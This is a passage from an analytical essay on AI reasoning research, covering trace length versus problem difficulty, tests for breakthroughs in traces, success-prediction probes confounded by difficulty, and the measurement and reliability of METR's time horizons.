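In a separate experiment, Shen and colleagues did vary length, training on sets of 300 problems that they describe as equally difficult. As the traces grew from 1,500 tokens to 12,000, accuracy rose from 87.6% to nearly 93% on MATH-500 and from 56.9% to over 63% on GPQA-Diamond, or about two points per doubling of length. But the set with the longest traces also contained eight times as much training text as the set with the shortest, so it would be fairer to compare training on 2,400 short traces with training on 300 long ones. Shen and colleagues also don't explain how they matched difficulty, and problems with longer traces are usually harder.

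Joining two unrelated problems, such as one about a blacksmith and one about hot dogs, doesn't change the complexity of either. But the joined and single problems may have differed in subject as well as difficulty, since the printed example of a difficult problem is about physics and the easy examples are arithmetic.

The problems written from four concepts are a much weaker control. Under the instructions for the long set, problems were supposed to have concepts that interact, a solution method that isn't obvious, and a "bottleneck" where the solver must think deeply. They were not supposed to be difficult only because they had more steps. The instructions for the difficult set included all of this in almost the same words. The two sets may therefore have been about equally complex, which would explain why training on them gave such similar results.

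Joining problems still seems to be an easy way to make useful training data. Shen and colleagues trained a model, Long1K-32B, on 1,000 examples, 800 of which were joined problems. It scored 95.6% on MATH-500, more than any of the five models they compared it with. On AIME 2024, however, it scored 50.7%, while s1.1-32B, also trained on about 1,000 examples, scored 64.7%. The evidence supports the claim that easier problems can train a model about as well as harder ones if their traces are similarly long, which is narrower than the claim in the paper's title.

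### Do reasoning traces contain breakthroughs?

Some researchers believe reasoning traces contain breakthroughs, moments when the model suddenly becomes likely to solve the problem. They look for these moments by cutting a trace at various points and letting the model continue from each point with a fixed number of tokens. If most continuations fail from one point but succeed from a later one, the text in between looks like a breakthrough.

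The uncontrolled factor is the amount of work left. Suppose a routine calculation takes 3,000 tokens and each continuation is limited to 1,000. The model will fail if it starts from the beginning and succeed if it starts from token 2,000, even though nothing special happened at that point.

Bulut (2026), in *It's the Problem, Not the Path*, controlled for this by also letting the model start again from nothing with the same total number of tokens:

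advantage = success when continuing from token t with B more tokens − success when restarting with t + B tokens

If the model continues from token 3,072 with 1,024 more tokens, for example, the fair comparison is a new attempt with 4,096.

Bulut tested two small models, Gemma-4 E4B and Ministral-3 3B, on 89 problems from MATH, a total of 178 model-problem pairs. To count as a breakthrough, a point in the trace needed a success rate of at least 75% and an advantage of at least 50 percentage points. Bulut also excluded problems that the model could usually solve in a new attempt with 4,096 tokens. Only one of the 178 pairs qualified.

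That fraction may understate how common breakthroughs are, because many of the cases had little chance of showing one. The model never reached the required success rate in 84 cases, and it reached that rate within the first 16 tokens in another 43. Still, only one of the remaining 51 cases qualified as a breakthrough.

Continuing from the earlier reasoning worked better than restarting in all nine cases that allowed an exact comparison, with a median advantage of 31 points. This overstates the typical benefit, because Bulut chose these cases from those where continuations had succeeded. With up to 8,192 tokens, new attempts also reached the 75% threshold in 11 of 13 such cases. For these models, a partial trace mostly saved tokens and rarely led to a solution that a new attempt couldn't reach.

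The restarts also help explain why each model failed. Among problems that a model did not solve almost immediately, Ministral solved none from scratch with 1,024 tokens but 79% with 8,192, while Gemma solved 10% to 12% whatever the budget. A larger budget would therefore fix many of Ministral's failures but few of Gemma's, at least within this range.

### Can the start of a trace predict success?

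Other researchers use probes, which are small statistical models, to predict from a language model's internal activity whether an attempt will succeed. They usually measure performance by AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. This is the chance that the probe scores a randomly chosen successful attempt higher than a randomly chosen failed one, with ties counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. Published probes have reached 0.79 to 0.95, in some cases using only the first few tokens of the trace.

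A probe can score well at predicting success just by detecting which problems are hard. Suppose a model succeeds on nine of ten attempts at an easy problem and one of ten attempts at a hard one. A predictor that gives every attempt at the easy problem the same high score, and every attempt at the hard one the same low score, uses no information about individual attempts. Of the 10 × 10 = 100 possible pairs of a success and a failure, it ranks 81 correctly and one incorrectly. The other 18 are ties because both attempts are at the same problem. Its AUROC is therefore 0.81 + 0.18/2 = 0.90.

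Bulut separates these two kinds of pair with a formula:

overall AUROC = λ × AUROC within problems + (1 − λ) × AUROC between problems

Here λ is the share of pairs in which both attempts are at the same problem. In the example, λ is 0.18 and the AUROC within problems is 0.5, since the predictor can't distinguish two attempts at the same problem. If a study has only one attempt per problem, λ is zero, and a high AUROC can't be evidence that the probe has learned anything about the attempt itself.

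Bulut then tested how well difficulty alone predicts whether an attempt succeeds, using 192,315 public solutions by DeepSeek-R1 to 91,573 problems. The predictor scored each attempt by how often R1's other attempts at the same problem had succeeded, without using the trace. For 92% of the problems, there was only one other attempt. The predictor's AUROC was 0.873, well within the range of the published probes.

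Bulut rebuilt a probe from an earlier study, using a public set of 128 MATH problems with 256 attempts each by a small model trained on R1's outputs. After four tokens, the probe's overall AUROC was 0.849, close to the 0.84 in the original study. Bulut then compared attempts at the same problem, using the 22 problems with enough successes and failures. The AUROC fell to 0.496 (95% confidence interval 0.466 to 0.527), which showed that the probe had been detecting how difficult a problem was rather than whether an attempt was going badly.

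A probe can detect some failures from the start of a trace, though. Separate probes for each problem reached AUROCs of 0.78 to 0.92 after four tokens on three of the 22 problems. In two of those three, the failed responses were four to six times shorter than the successful ones, apparently because the model had answered without reasoning. This early signal was small on average and doesn't account for the high overall score.

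Bulut's own experiment with the two small models is less conclusive. A predictor that used only facts about the question, including its length, topic and difficulty label, reached an AUROC of 0.83. Adding measurements from the first 512 tokens of the trace raised this to 0.85. But the test included only 33 attempts, so the true gain could plausibly be anywhere from below zero to 0.167.

### Does a sprawling trace cause mistakes?

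The shape of a trace may also reflect the problem's difficulty. In *Reasoning Structure of Large Language Models*, Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues (2026) turned traces into graphs in which each node is a claim, such as that a certain square contains a tent, and edges connect claims to the ones derived from them. In 85 traces that solved Tents puzzles, the share of correct claims tended to be lower in larger graphs (a correlation of −0.67), in wider graphs, where many claims stand side by side (−0.62), and in traces with more tokens (−0.58).

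Berdoz and colleagues argue that all three measures mainly track difficulty, because harder puzzles produce larger graphs, longer traces and more mistakes. On this account, the correlation between sprawling reasoning and errors doesn't show that one causes the other.

A comparison of traces for grids of the same size partly controls for difficulty. The correlation between token count and correct claims was −0.32 for 4 × 4 grids and −0.77 for 7 × 7 grids, so grid size can't explain the whole relationship. But puzzles of the same size can differ in difficulty, and these figures combine three models that may differ in accuracy and in how much they write. Comparing many traces by one model on one puzzle, as Bulut did with MATH problems, would be a better test.

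Berdoz and colleagues propose another measure, which estimates how concentrated the reasoning is on a few claims and adjusts for the size of the graph. It had almost no correlation with token count (−0.05) and a modest one with the share of correct claims (0.33). It was 57% lower in failed traces than in correct ones from puzzles of the same size. There were only ten failed traces, but the measure may reflect something about the reasoning that length does not.

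### What do time horizons measure?

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, rates tasks by how long they take people. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) introduced the 50% time horizon, the human completion time of tasks that a model completes with a 50% success rate. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the horizon measures a task's difficulty, not how long a model spends on it. The horizon has been doubling every few months, which means models are completing more difficult tasks, though people often describe them as handling longer ones.

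How long a task takes a person depends on both how much work there is and how hard it is. Suppose a programmer takes an hour to update 60 files, at one minute each, and another hour to track down an obscure bug that takes seconds to fix. A model that updates each file correctly 99.9% of the time will complete the first task about 94% of the time, but we can't tell from this how likely it is to find the bug.

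METR counts 1,000 separate one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done 1,000 times, because many people could work on them in parallel. This excludes the most obvious kind of long but easy task, but a task can still be long because it consists of many easy steps that depend on one another.

The philosopher Toby Ord suggested in 2025 that a model might have a constant chance of failing for each minute that a task takes a person. This is the compounding-error formula with human minutes in place of steps. If h is the 50% time horizon and t is the length of the task, then

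success = 0.5^(t/h)

The model would then succeed 80% of the time on tasks about a third as long as its 50% horizon, and 99% of the time on tasks about one-seventieth as long.

METR's results for individual tasks don't fit a single failure rate. GPT-5, which had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes, always succeeded at about a third of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Under Ord's formula, its chance of success on these tasks would range from 40% to 63%, so with six attempts at each task, it should have succeeded every time on at most 7% of them and failed every time on at most 5%. Tasks that take people equally long must therefore differ greatly in how hard they are for GPT-5.

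A constant failure rate could still describe the average over many tasks, but the curves METR (2026) compared in a March research note don't settle whether it does. METR's standard curve gave Claude Opus 4.6 a 50% horizon of about 12 hours and an 80% horizon of little more than one hour, while Ord's formula would put the 80% horizon at nearly four. The standard curve is sensitive to a few failures on very short tasks. When METR changed the data so that Opus never failed a task under 15 minutes, the two horizons became 9 hours and just over 2, much closer to Ord's ratio. A Weibull curve, which includes a constant failure rate as a special case, predicted unseen results about as well as most of the alternatives.

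### How reliable are the horizons?

Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, compared how long tasks take humans with how difficult they are for AI, using 228 METR tasks and 26 models. They estimated each task's difficulty from the models' successes and failures. Difficulty generally rose with human completion time but hardly changed between 2 and 30 minutes. A model's time horizon can therefore grow tenfold from 3 to 30 minutes with much less improvement than it needs to grow tenfold again, from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

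Nguyen and Fithian's finding weakens comparisons between older models more than comparisons between recent models, whose horizons are well above 30 minutes. They don't dispute that horizons have grown exponentially. But Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that no existing measure of AI ability has units of equal size, so exponential growth in horizons, which are measured in human time, needn't mean exponential improvement in ability.

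The human times are also uncertain. For 29% of the tasks, METR had no usable measurement and relied on an expert's estimate. METR found that 80% of such estimates were within a factor of four of the true time. The uncertainty is greater for long tasks, because there are few of them and their times are more often estimated. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gives a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for Opus 4.6. Cotra, who works at METR, doesn't take the central estimate of 12 hours literally.

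The choice of tasks matters even more, and METR considers it the main source of uncertainty. When METR left out all publicly available tasks, Opus 4.6's horizon fell from 12 hours to about 7. Nearly all of the drop came from RE-Bench, a set of five machine-learning tasks on which Opus did very well. METR found no sign that this success was illegitimate, and Anthropic said it hadn't trained on the tasks. Opus seems to be particularly good at optimization tasks like these.

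In November 2026, METR added much longer and more open-ended tasks, as Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that time horizons are doubling roughly every 3.6 months.

Results were weaker on tasks that need judgment. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's staff found none of the evaluations designed by AI models useful, and that models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Two week-long tasks may therefore pose very different challenges for a model if one has a checkable result and the other depends on judgment.

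The growth in time horizons is strong evidence that models have become much better at the kinds of tasks METR uses. It doesn't show how much of the improvement comes from making fewer mistakes over many steps and how much from solving harder individual steps. To find out, METR could rate the difficulty of each task's hardest step and compare models' results on tasks that take people equally long.

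### How the mix of tasks can reverse a ranking

The mix of long and complex tasks can even determine which of two models looks better. Suppose two models have these success rates:

| | Long, simple tasks | Short, complex tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 90% | 40% |
| Model B | 70% | 60% |

Model A solves 90% of long tasks and 40% of complex ones, while Model B solves 70% and 60%. On a benchmark with 80 long tasks and 20 complex ones, Model A solves 80 tasks and Model B solves 68. On a benchmark with 20 long tasks and 80 complex ones, the ranking reverses, with Model A solving 50 and Model B solving 62. With equal numbers of each kind, they tie at 65%.

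This reversal is possible only because each model is better at a different kind of task. If Model A were better at both, it would score higher on any mix, as long as both models took the same test. Publishing all four success rates would show which situation applies and let readers weight the tasks to match the work they need done.
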